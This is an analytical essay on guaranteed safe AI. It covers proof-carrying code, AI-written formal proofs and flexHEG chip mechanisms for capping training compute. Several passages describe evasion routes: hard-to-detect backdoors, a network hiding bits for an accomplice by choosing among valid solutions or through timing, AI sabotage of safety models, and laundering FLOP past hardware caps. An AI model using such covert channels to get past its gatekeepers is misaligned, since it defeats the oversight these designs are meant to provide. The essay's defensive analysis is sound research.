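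Peter McCluskey reviewed the paper favourably on the blog Bayesian Investor but thought this part of the argument "goes a bit too far". McCluskey found it reasonable only if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and have unlimited computing power to search for proofs. They are more likely to ask for too much or too little, and if they ask for more than safety requires, the lack of a proof doesn't show that a system is dangerous.

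Omohundro has since made a more cautious claim, writing in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is "very likely to be unsafe". This is a generalisation about engineering rather than a theorem, and it is easier to defend. The proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 produced good evidence for it.

### Guarantees weaker than proof

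Dalrymple and colleagues accept a wider range of evidence, as the levels of their scale for verifiers show:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Whatever tests the evaluators happen to think of |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random, to cover more cases |
| 4 | Automatic tests that adapt to the system's responses ("black-box fuzzing") |
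| 5 | Automatic tests that also use the system's internal states ("white-box fuzzing") |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same coverage, with a search that begins where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | The same, plus a calculation of how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
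| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A formal proof that a program never breaks a rule belongs at level 9, just above their threshold for strong guarantees. They see no need for a higher level in that case, because people only have to understand the short program that checks the proof.

The lower levels can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. A developer can also build in a hidden fault, or backdoor, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it.

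Testing can still support an estimate of how often a system fails. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This inference is rather weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. It takes about three million failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same. Human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the old record a poor guide.

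Engineers can make failure less likely by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. An intelligent attacker may break that independence by choosing a trick that defeats both.

Dickson said that the claims for guaranteed safe AI would be much more reasonable if advocates offered only rough estimates of failure rates, but that an estimate would be much less interesting than a guarantee, even if it showed that a DNA synthesiser would make a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time. Ammann replied that this is a false choice between certainty and estimates, because a proof can establish a firm upper limit on a probability. Ammann is right that such a limit is a guarantee, but it has to be very low for a chip that runs many programs. If each of 100 programs has an independent 1% chance of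 breaking a rule, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

### Replacing neural networks with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023) argued that machine learning already beat people at discovering algorithms for many purposes, such as translation and image generation. People would still write the specification. The paper described generating the code and the proof as the two hard tasks, and advised that producing them together is often better than writing the code first.

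Machine learning stores what it learns in neural networks, which are difficult to verify. A network computes its output by combining the input with its weights, which can number in the billions. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Proofs are simpler if they treat the weights as exact real numbers, but computers round, so a proof that ignores rounding errors does not apply to the network as it runs on the computer. For example, a computer that keeps about 16 significant digits calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, because rounding removes the 1.

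Researchers can prove things about much smaller networks, and a common method shows why size is such a problem. The method calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each pass on x unchanged, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that records only ranges can establish only that it lies between −1 and 1. This imprecision builds up over many layers until the final range is too wide to be useful. More elaborate methods track some of the relationships between units but require more computation. Omohundro recommends a textbook on these methods in a comment under Ammann's post, but accepts that they are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

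Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose removing the networks before deployment, a view they call controversial. In the future they describe, "the only AGI that ever gets deployed consists of proof-carrying code".

Tegmark and Omohundro reason that neural networks are special only while they learn. A small change to a network's weights makes a small change to its error, so training can improve the network step by step. A search through all possible Python programs has no such gradient to follow. After training, however, the network is just one way to carry out a computation. They expect that ordinary parallel code could do the same job on the same GPUs just as fast, or perhaps faster.

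They suggest two ways to obtain this code. One is to have a language model write it directly, as a physicist can turn an intuitive sense of how objects fall into an equation and then a program. But they worry that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code would already have to be an AGI, and some researchers think that would be too late.

Alternatively, another AI could study the trained network from outside. This would be an automated form of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network do. One proposed measure of progress is a set of puzzles with known answers. For example, researchers would train a network to sort lists, using examples produced by the sorting program Quicksort, and other researchers would try to recover the sorting method it had learned. Dalrymple and colleagues include replacing networks in their own programme, but only as one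 of several approaches.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that explicit software will be uncompetitive with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People should use explicit software where it works better, but neural networks will still do the other tasks, and someone will still have to address the risks of using them.

The disagreement is about how far a network's knowledge can be condensed. Sorting has a short algorithm and an exact specification, but a good translator may depend on millions of small facts about usage that no short program can capture, and nobody has a formal definition of a good translation to use in a proof. Code extracted from such a network might be nearly as hard to verify as the weights. Tegmark and Omohundro show that ordinary code could be as efficient as a network, but they do not show that the knowledge in a language model has a form that people or proof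 tools can handle.

McCluskey raised another objection in the Bayesian Investor review, and it is a particular problem for hardware that runs only certified programs. The plan needs neural networks to discover algorithms, but training a network means running it repeatedly before anyone has proved it safe. McCluskey's first reaction was that the strategy would make it impossible to train new AI on high-end GPUs.

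One solution would be to prove that no information about the network can leave the training run except through the process that proves its safety. McCluskey did not rule out that a future AI could do this. But the restriction would seriously hamper developers, because they could no longer test an unproven network to find out why the proof had failed.

A rule that only caps computation avoids this problem, because the program that trains a network is ordinary code. A developer could prove that this program stays within its own memory and stops after a fixed number of operations. That would be enough to show that the program obeys the cap, but not what the finished network can do.

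Despite these doubts, McCluskey estimated a roughly 50% chance that the strategy would significantly reduce the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it. McCluskey suspected that proofs would be out of reach for anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but thought the benefits justified trying. Devoting a great deal of computing power to proofs, McCluskey thought, might produce surprising results.

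### Checking what a network produces

Omohundro addresses the problem of intractable weights by leaving the network unverified and putting a "gatekeeper" between it and the world, which works like a provable contract. According to his comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the network may compute anything, but its solution takes effect only if it comes with a valid proof that the solution meets the specification. Ammann similarly replies that guaranteed safe AI guarantees nothing about the internals of large models, since its guarantees concern a formal model of the world.

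This reply works well as a defense of Dalrymple and colleagues, who had written that a guarantee can hold even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. It fits the 2023 paper less well because Tegmark and Omohundro expected deployed AI to consist of verified code, although they mention that inscrutable systems could prove that their recommended actions are safe.

The gatekeeper also changes the role of the hardware. A GPU that hosts the network runs an unproven program, which the original rule prohibited. The proof requirement applies instead to the devices that the network would control, such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser. If someone steals the network and runs it on a GPU that has no gatekeeper, they can use it however they like.

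A network could also hide something harmful in a solution that passes the check. If 1,024 different programs all satisfy the specification, the network can pass on 10 bits of information, perhaps to an accomplice, by choosing one of them. Ammann would also require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The network could then only give the answer or decline to answer, which limits it to one bit. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, Ammann would instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

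The idea is sound but narrow, because useful programs and engineering designs almost never have a single correct answer the way sorting a list of numbers does. One commenter under the post asked Ammann to estimate what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only for tasks with provably sound and unique answers. Another pointed out that an AI could also send information through the time or energy it takes to answer.

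Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would keep using such systems only to solve problems. A "tool AI" answers questions and takes no actions of its own. But somebody could ask it which commands a robot should execute next, then send those commands to the robot. If a short loop reports the result back and asks again, the tool has become an agent. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that this trivial loop is the only general difference between a tool AI and an agent.

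Omohundro accepts the danger and says it is why gatekeepers are needed. If anyone can turn a tool into an agent, the infrastructure around it has to block harmful actions. Omohundro adds that this would be easier if powerful AI required trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. In Omohundro's view, however, recent results with small models suggest that even AI on mobile phones may become capable of harm. A proof requirement that covered only the most powerful chips would then miss some of the danger.

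Events have supported Hatfield-Dodds on the loop. Even the systems that wrote the most impressive formal proofs of 2026 were teams of AI agents.

### Whether AI would help in time

Everyone in this debate expected AI to get better at finding proofs. Dickson's fourth limitation concerns the work of modelling a threat and specifying what counts as safe, which has to be done before the proof. An AGI, on the usual definition, would be about as good as a human expert. Human experts have spent something like millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain scanning, and their models are still far from what the advocates need. Dickson therefore doubts that even several orders of magnitude more experts would be enough, and argues that major help would have to come from superintelligence, by which time it would be "too late".

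Ammann replies that AI can speed up modelling long before that. A mathematical modelling assistant could work much like the assistants programmers already use. It could suggest changes to a model, or look for consequences that would surprise its human author, and so reveal gaps and contradictions. Ammann does not want to automate the work completely and would still have people audit the finished model, because otherwise mistakes or deliberate sabotage by the AI could go unnoticed.

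As evidence of progress, Ammann noted that success rates on miniF2F, a test of competition mathematics problems written in formal language, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. But that test measures the ability to find proofs, which Dickson had already conceded. Ammann's other example, an AI agent called WorldCoder, is more relevant because it writes its model of the world as a program, though the worlds it models are far simpler than a human body.

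### Proofs written by AI in 2026

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited an AI system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in the Metamath collection. They suspected that automated theorem proving was about to change as quickly as several other fields of AI had from around 2014.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof, from 1995, was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Mathematicians had begun a multi-year project in 2024 to translate it into Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's Claude model formalized the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

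Those intermediate theorems bear out another prediction, that AI would master long proofs by splitting them into shorter ones. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines. Anthropic reports that Lean checked the whole proof and that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against a valid proof of the wrong statement, a separate tool also confirmed, according to Anthropic, that the theorem proved matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

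The usual benchmark for software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that human experts verified. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times as much proof as seL4 needed.

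The work began with existing tests for the 123 libraries, all of which belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A Russian-language news item, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that the program would not fail on *any* input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. On the scale proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, replacing testing with proof moved the same test from level 4 or 5 to level 9.

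While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. These bugs are the evidence for Omohundro's cautious version of the "only path" argument, since many of the libraries were still unsafe after heavy testing.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the library proofs mostly show that the code doesn't crash. A library can pass and still return wrong answers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs also cover only those 239 entry points and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. In at least one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published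 standard.

Google researchers proved deeper properties in November, when *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. They proved, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. The proofs apply to the machine code of the unmodified library.

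The project's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor carries out instructions. An error in those lines could make every proof in the project worthless. Tegmark and Omohundro had said that people would need to understand only the checker and the specification. This is still true, but 26,000 lines is nearly 90 times as long as their example of a 300-line checker.

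Both teams worked with compiled machine code, as did the security company Zellic. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the entire run of a Linux program on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. A proof about compiled code holds even if the compiler has bugs. Such a proof also suits proof-gated hardware, which receives compiled programs.

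None of these projects dealt with GPU machine code. RISC-V, x86 and the ARM processors in the Signal project are general-purpose processors, and the Anthropic proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, whereas a GPU runs thousands of operations at once. Building a GPU that requires proofs would first take an equally careful description of how the GPU works. The proofs would also be long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, although the chip would have to check them only once.

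A better immediate use of verification is on the software that guards the chip, which is small and conventional and rarely changes. The twenty person-years of expert work needed to verify it were a serious obstacle, which AI has now largely removed.

### What the new proofs leave open

Martin Kleppmann had predicted much of this a year earlier. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that proofs are an ideal task for language models because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. No such checker exists for specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling", and the choice of assumptions. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise some of the company's own software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts.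 They welcome the result but point out that it does not show the code is correct.

Dickson's fourth limitation therefore looks about half right. AI has helped with specifications for software without being superintelligent. The Anthropic project derived them from existing tests, and the Google researchers used an AI agent under human guidance. But the "world" in these specifications is a processor with a published manual, or a protocol that cryptographers designed to be analysed. None of the projects modelled a virus, a human body or a political campaign, which were the threats Dickson had in mind.

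In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) believes that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A regulator who required "verified" programs would therefore have to state which property the proof must cover.

The prediction that verified code would replace neural networks has not come true. The programs in these projects are all conventional software, and the AI that wrote the proofs is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has verified. Proof-writing AI has made great progress in verifying the code around large models, but almost none in verifying the models themselves.

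Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that interpretability would close this gap. It would first help people diagnose whether a network is trustworthy, then help them improve it, and finally let them guarantee its trustworthiness by converting what it had learned into verified code. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is progress on diagnosis, but the guarantee would require a complete account of the model's mechanisms,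 which is no longer the team's main goal.

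## Checking workloads on the chip

A chip that accepts only certified programs needs a checker between the owner and the processor. Tegmark and Omohundro say the security of their system depends on the hardware that checks proofs, but they do not specify how to build it. They require only that compliant hardware cannot run non-compliant code. An engineer would still have to decide where the checker goes, what it reads, and how to stop the owner from sending instructions to the processor by another route.

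The flexHEG proposals address these questions, but they moved away from proof as they became more detailed. In the 2025 version, a small processor beside the AI chip measures what the chip does and signs a record of it, and developers do not have to prove anything about their programs.

### The interlock

The first mechanism appears in the 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. An "accelerator interlock" would force instructions to pass through a compliance processor before they could reach the AI chip. ("Accelerator" is the general term for GPUs and other chips that specialise in AI work.) The memo suggests several kinds of information that the compliance processor could use:

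- A static analysis examines a planned computation before it starts, for example to find the largest number of FLOP it could need.
- Performance counters and runtime traces record what the chip does while it works.
- Authenticated messages from compliance processors on other chips describe the rest of the cluster.
- A tamper-protected clock supplies the time and, optionally, a satellite signal supplies the location.

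Static analysis is the closest of these to proof-carrying code, because it gives an answer before the program runs. But the developer supplies no proof, so the compliance processor has to determine whether the program stays under the limit. This is easy for a fixed list of multiplications and much harder for a program whose number of operations depends on its data.

The messages between chips matter because a large training run uses thousands of chips, and each chip on its own seems only to multiply matrices. A chip cannot enforce a cap on the whole run using only its own records.

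### What the guarantee processor can observe

In the 2025 design, the compliance processor becomes the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues place it between the AI chip and the rest of the world, inside the same tamper-detecting casing as the chip. Ideally it would have access to everything that enters or leaves the chip and to some of the chip's internal state. One guarantee processor could serve several AI chips.

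Petrie and Aarne review possible sources of data. The chip's memory holds the model's weights, so direct access to it would help confirm claims about the model's structure. The instructions show which operations were requested, but they are good evidence only if the chip executes them faithfully. Network traffic shows how chips divide a job. Performance counters count operations, and power consumption provides a rough check on that count that is difficult to fake without altering the hardware. An existing prototype relies on fine-grained power measurements. Using several sources would force anyone cheating to falsify all of them consistently.

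A device that only monitors the chip can receive false readings, and the owner can unplug it. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend an interlock, their term for any flexHEG component on the main data path. If all data and instructions must pass through the interlock to enter the chip, the owner cannot use the chip without it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a shorter description of the design from the US think tank IFP, gives the same reason for an interlock, which is that nobody then needs to trust the rest of the hardware.

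An interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, which makes the interlock easier to move from one type of chip to another. But the chip can do more work on its inputs than its owner admits, so the guarantee processor still needs some evidence about what happens inside the chip.

The interlock also has to keep up with the traffic, and the closer it sits to the chip's core, the more traffic there is. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring chips over a fast link (NVLink), and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting one byte takes roughly 75 operations. The chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the encryption would take work equal to this share of its capacity:

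- all memory traffic: 3 × 10¹² × 75 ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵), or about 11%
- all traffic with neighbouring chips: about 3%
- all traffic to the wider network: about 0.5%

Their rough guess is that an extra cost becomes significant at 1–2% in ordinary conditions, or at 5% where regulations require the device. An interlock on the network connection fits well within those limits, but one on the memory probably does not, unless dedicated circuits reduce the cost of encryption.

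Guarantee processors can also use encryption to control which devices take part in a computation. Before a run starts, the developer declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends the key, in encrypted form, only to the devices on its list, so other chips can't read the data. In one version of this protocol, the devices must first ask an outside authority for permission, which gives the authority a record of every cluster. In another, they look up each other's public keys in a local table without reporting to anyone. In both versions, a single compromised device could read, and perhaps forge, messages from every device whose key it holds.

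### Where to put it, and how soon

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI hardware. The more secure ones take longer.

| Option | Assurance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or its circuit board | Highest, because signals inside a chip are hard to alter and the guard is hard to detach | 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work |
| Add a separate part to existing hardware | Lower, because an attacker can more easily separate the part from the chip | Perhaps 2 to 4 years, if integration goes smoothly |
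| Load new firmware onto processors that the hardware already contains | Limited by the protections already on the device, and hard for outsiders to audit | Perhaps 2 to 4 years, with help from the component's manufacturer |
| Run software that uses existing security features | Lowest against an owner with laboratory equipment, and it cannot block anything | Soonest |

The first estimate is the sum of two others. Changing all the leading chip designs might take 1 to 4 years, and the older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. Petrie and Aarne also say that flexHEGs should be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. For built-in hardware, that date conflicts with the estimate. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the report was dated, the new chips would not have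 displaced the old ones until about the end of 2028.

A software option could be ready soonest because current processors already offer "trusted execution environments", protected areas that sign a record of the programs loaded into them. An auditor who also receives the full logs can confirm that a model came from the stated code and data. But the owner can still run other programs outside the protected area, so this option cannot enforce rules about what the chip runs.

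Workload checks in firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components, would operate closer to the chip. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, and those that handle communication with the host computer can access everything on the GPU. New firmware for these processors would need the manufacturer's signature. An attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat this protection by disturbing the voltage at the exact moment the signature is checked.

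For an outside team, Petrie and Aarne prefer replacing or reprogramming the network card, which connects a group of AI chips to the rest of the data centre. The card sits on a data path, it often includes encryption circuits and a programmable processor, and customers can swap it without redesigning the chip. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers.

The network-card version of the interlock could exist soonest, but it would leave a good deal unobserved. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, the 72 chips in a rack exchange data over NVLink, and the network cards handle only data passing between racks and the wider network. To monitor activity within the rack, the card would have to read the chips' memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might falsify these readings as they pass through other components, and that Nvidia's existing security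 mode blocks outside devices from reading that memory.

### Deciding whether a workload complies

Access to data does not settle whether a computation obeys a rule. Somebody, or some program, has to interpret the data.

The simplest method is to keep logs for a human auditor. The device records fingerprints of the chip's memory at random moments. Later the developer hands over full copies of the memory that match the fingerprints, with the code and data needed to explain how it changed from one copy to the next. This needs little new technology, but it exposes trade secrets and takes a lot of skilled engineers' time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the logs, like an aircraft's black box, could stay with the owner unless there is an incident.

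Software could instead scan workloads for suspicious patterns without asking the developer for anything. The scanner will sometimes flag permitted workloads and miss forbidden ones, and a developer who does not mind getting caught can keep adjusting a forbidden program until it passes. This is riskier for a developer who wants to stay undetected, because inspectors can run an improved scanner over old logs. The scanner might be a language model that runs on the owner's premises, so that no information leaks out.

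A stricter method gives developers access to the hardware only through an approved programming framework. If the framework has no command for a certain kind of operation, developers cannot write programs that perform it. Developers would have to change how they work, and an existing framework adapted for this purpose might contain security holes because its designers did not build it to withstand attack.

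Petrie and Aarne see the most promise in a fourth method, in which developers declare their computations as a *compute graph*. The graph lists the operations, such as "multiply these two matrices", and shows which results feed into which later steps. The declaration can be static, giving the whole graph in advance, or dynamic, reporting each operation as it happens.

Only the static kind resembles proof-gated compute, because the device can examine the whole plan before it allows the first step. Petrie and Aarne see two obstacles. The first is that some models choose their next operation according to the data. In a mixture of experts, for example, each piece of text passes through only a few parts of the network, and nobody can list the route in advance. The second is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given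 non-trivial property. They are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads.

A cap on computation may depend little on which of a model's weights are used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (weights) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. An upper limit on the number of operations can be based on the 37 billion figure without specifying which parameters are used. Proof-carrying code is still possible despite Rice's theorem, because the checker can reject programs that come without a proof.

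Petrie and Aarne nonetheless recommend dynamic declarations as the main research goal. These log what happened, which requires no prediction, so neither obstacle arises. The drawback is that the evidence builds up while the program runs.

The log also needs checking, since a developer could declare one operation and perform another. If the chip is trustworthy, the guarantee processor can read the instructions and trust them. Otherwise it can pick results at random, repeat part of the calculation and compare the answers. To double-check one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, it would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

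Random checks catch large frauds much better than small ones. Suppose one declared result in a hundred is false and the guarantee processor randomly rechecks 500 results. The chance that it misses every false one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If one result in a million is false, the chance is 99.95%. This is tolerable for a FLOP cap, because nobody can hide a huge training run in a handful of false entries. Random checks would be a poor defence for a rule that a single operation could break. Rechecking declared operations also cannot reveal work that the developer never declared, so the device would still need to measure time, power or memory to show that the chip did nothing else.

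The logs grow quickly. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip starts about ten batches of instructions a second and that each batch takes a kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then produce a gigabyte of log every second, and a million chips would produce log data faster than a solid-state drive can write it. No single device could hold the full record, so the guarantee processors would have to summarise it as they go. Nobody has worked out how to do this for most rules, though the count of FLOP is an exception.

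### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and colleagues describe the count in terms of receipts. If chips A, B and C contribute X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, their guarantee processors can combine the three receipts into one for X + Y + Z. They can then replace the total with a statement that the result took less than some limit L. The outsider receives only this statement, with a signature.

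Simple addition goes wrong when data travels back and forth. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two have performed only 3,000 between them. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each source:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
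2. Each interlock gives itself a new identity number and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches its complete log, which lists every source and the FLOP from each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For a source that is already there, it keeps the higher figure.

In the example, the second chip returns the entries "first chip: 2,000" and "second chip: 1,000". The first chip already has the first entry, so it adds only the second and gets 3,000. Even a log with a million sources takes up only about 30 megabytes.

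The log stays attached to the data wherever the data goes, which makes some obvious lies detectable. A company might say that 80% of its data centre serves customers when the whole building is training one model, or it might present one long training run as a series of unrelated short ones. In both cases, the final weights would carry a log of everything that could have influenced them.

The weak point is data from outside. A developer could save a half-trained model and reload it labeled as ordinary training data, which would erase its history. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering" and suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data and sign its fingerprint, or that the device could accept the data only after a long delay. The delay would slow this evasion but not prevent it. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, they calculate that a developer would need at least 30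 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in stages, though ten stages have only nine gaps between them, so the figure should be closer to 27 months.

Petrie and colleagues point out another loophole. Without falsifying any records, a developer could train the parts of a mixture of experts separately. Ten parts that each took 9 × 10²³ FLOP would all pass under a cap of 10²⁴, though the combined system took nine times the cap. Because the parts hardly communicate, their logs would show no link between them. Petrie and colleagues expect that dividing a model this way would limit how capable it could become, and they suggest lowering caps to account for the loophole. They also propose that developers report their training runs, so that a regulator could notice a batch of similar ones.

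Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock has an up-to-date count of its own chip's work, whether from performance counters, the instructions or the power supply. The whole procedure starts from this count but cannot check it, so any errors add up in the receipts.

### One training run, checked both ways

An example shows how this differs from proof. Suppose the rule forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer wants to train a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹² tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOP as 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four when training adjusts the weights. The run therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, within the limit.

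On a proof-gated chip, the developer has to prove a limit on the run's total computation before it begins. Say the program is a loop of a million steps, and each step handles a million tokens. If each token takes at most 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, one step takes at most 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A suitable invariant is that after *i* steps the total is at most *i* × 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The loop stops after a million steps, so the total cannot exceed 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A real proof would count the operations in the compiled program, because the per-token figure used here is a rule of thumb and the true number could be higher.

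It would also have to allow for breakdowns. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's training run for Llama 3 suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days. A program that repeats lost steps after each interruption needs a fixed limit on repetitions, or its total number of steps has no bound. Here the cap leaves room to repeat about 666,000 of the million steps.

On a flexHEG cluster of 1,000 chips, the developer simply starts the run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, it takes about 17 days. Each guarantee processor then has a receipt for 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The receipts total 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but the cluster releases only the signed statement "below 10²⁴", so a competitor doesn't learn the model's exact size.

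Suppose the developer doubles the training data, which raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁴. The proof-gated chip does not start the program because no valid proof exists. A flexHEG cluster that only verifies lets the run finish after about 35 days but cannot issue the certificate. One that also enforces the rule stops the run when it reaches the cap, on about day 29. If every counter reads half the true value, the cluster certifies the illegal run as "below 10²⁴", and this false certificate looks the same as a correct one.

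Proof is better at stopping a violation early, but receipts are still necessary. After the permitted run ends, the developer could load the finished weights into a second certified program, and then a third. Each program stays within the cap, but ten of them together put 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP into one model. To prevent this, the rule has to count the computation already used to produce the starting weights, which can't be determined by analyzing the new program. The chip needs a receipt, which is a signed record from the earlier run. A proof-gated chip that capped computation per model rather than per program would therefore also have to rely on measurements or records from other devices.

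The certificate also covers only one model. To show that it trained no larger model, the company would have to account for the full capacity of all its chips, including idle hours. Petrie and colleagues call this "compute accounting".

Neither method shows whether the model is safe, because a training run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP produces the same proof and receipts whether the data is poetry or virology papers.

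### Where formal proof remains

Petrie and Aarne's design does not require a formal proof about any workload. They mention formal verification twice, both times about the guard. They note that the security logic on Nvidia's small on-chip processors appears to have been formally verified, and they warn that a state that helps build flexHEGs could hide weaknesses in components too complex to verify.

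The designers compare an automatic check on the device to a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof, because it also keeps the developer's details private. But the check convinces only people who trust the device, whereas anyone can verify a real zero-knowledge proof by checking the mathematics. IFP explains that the designers accept this weaker guarantee because, although real zero-knowledge proofs could in theory verify some of the same claims without new hardware, they still require far too much computation for AI, which involves vastly more data than the blockchain systems that use them now.

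In the February 2025 talk, Dalrymple stayed somewhat closer to the original idea, with a secure processor that would block any code it had not checked and approved. Dalrymple described two options for a cluster. Each piece of data could carry a record of the computation behind it, as in the FLOP count, or the system could verify the entire computation in advance, and each chip would then only confirm that its own share was part of what had been approved. The second option is the closest thing to proof-gated compute in the flexHEG literature, but Petrie and Aarne's roadmap prioritizes the first.

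### Why anyone should trust the checker

A signed receipt is only as trustworthy as the device that signs it. Rival states would have to trust a processor that one of them may have designed or made, and a chip's owner would want to know that it contains no hidden means of spying or sabotage.

In the 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne's main proposal is to publish the guarantee processor's design and code, which is realistic because the processor is much smaller than an AI chip and contains no trade secrets. Inspectors would also scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design to check that the factory followed it. Another option is to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Their regular structure makes alterations easier to spot, and a saboteur in the factory cannot predict where the important logic will go. A third option is to buy processors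 from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and follow the majority. This protects against one false result, but Petrie and Aarne admit that it might also make it easier for a single bad processor to sabotage the chip.

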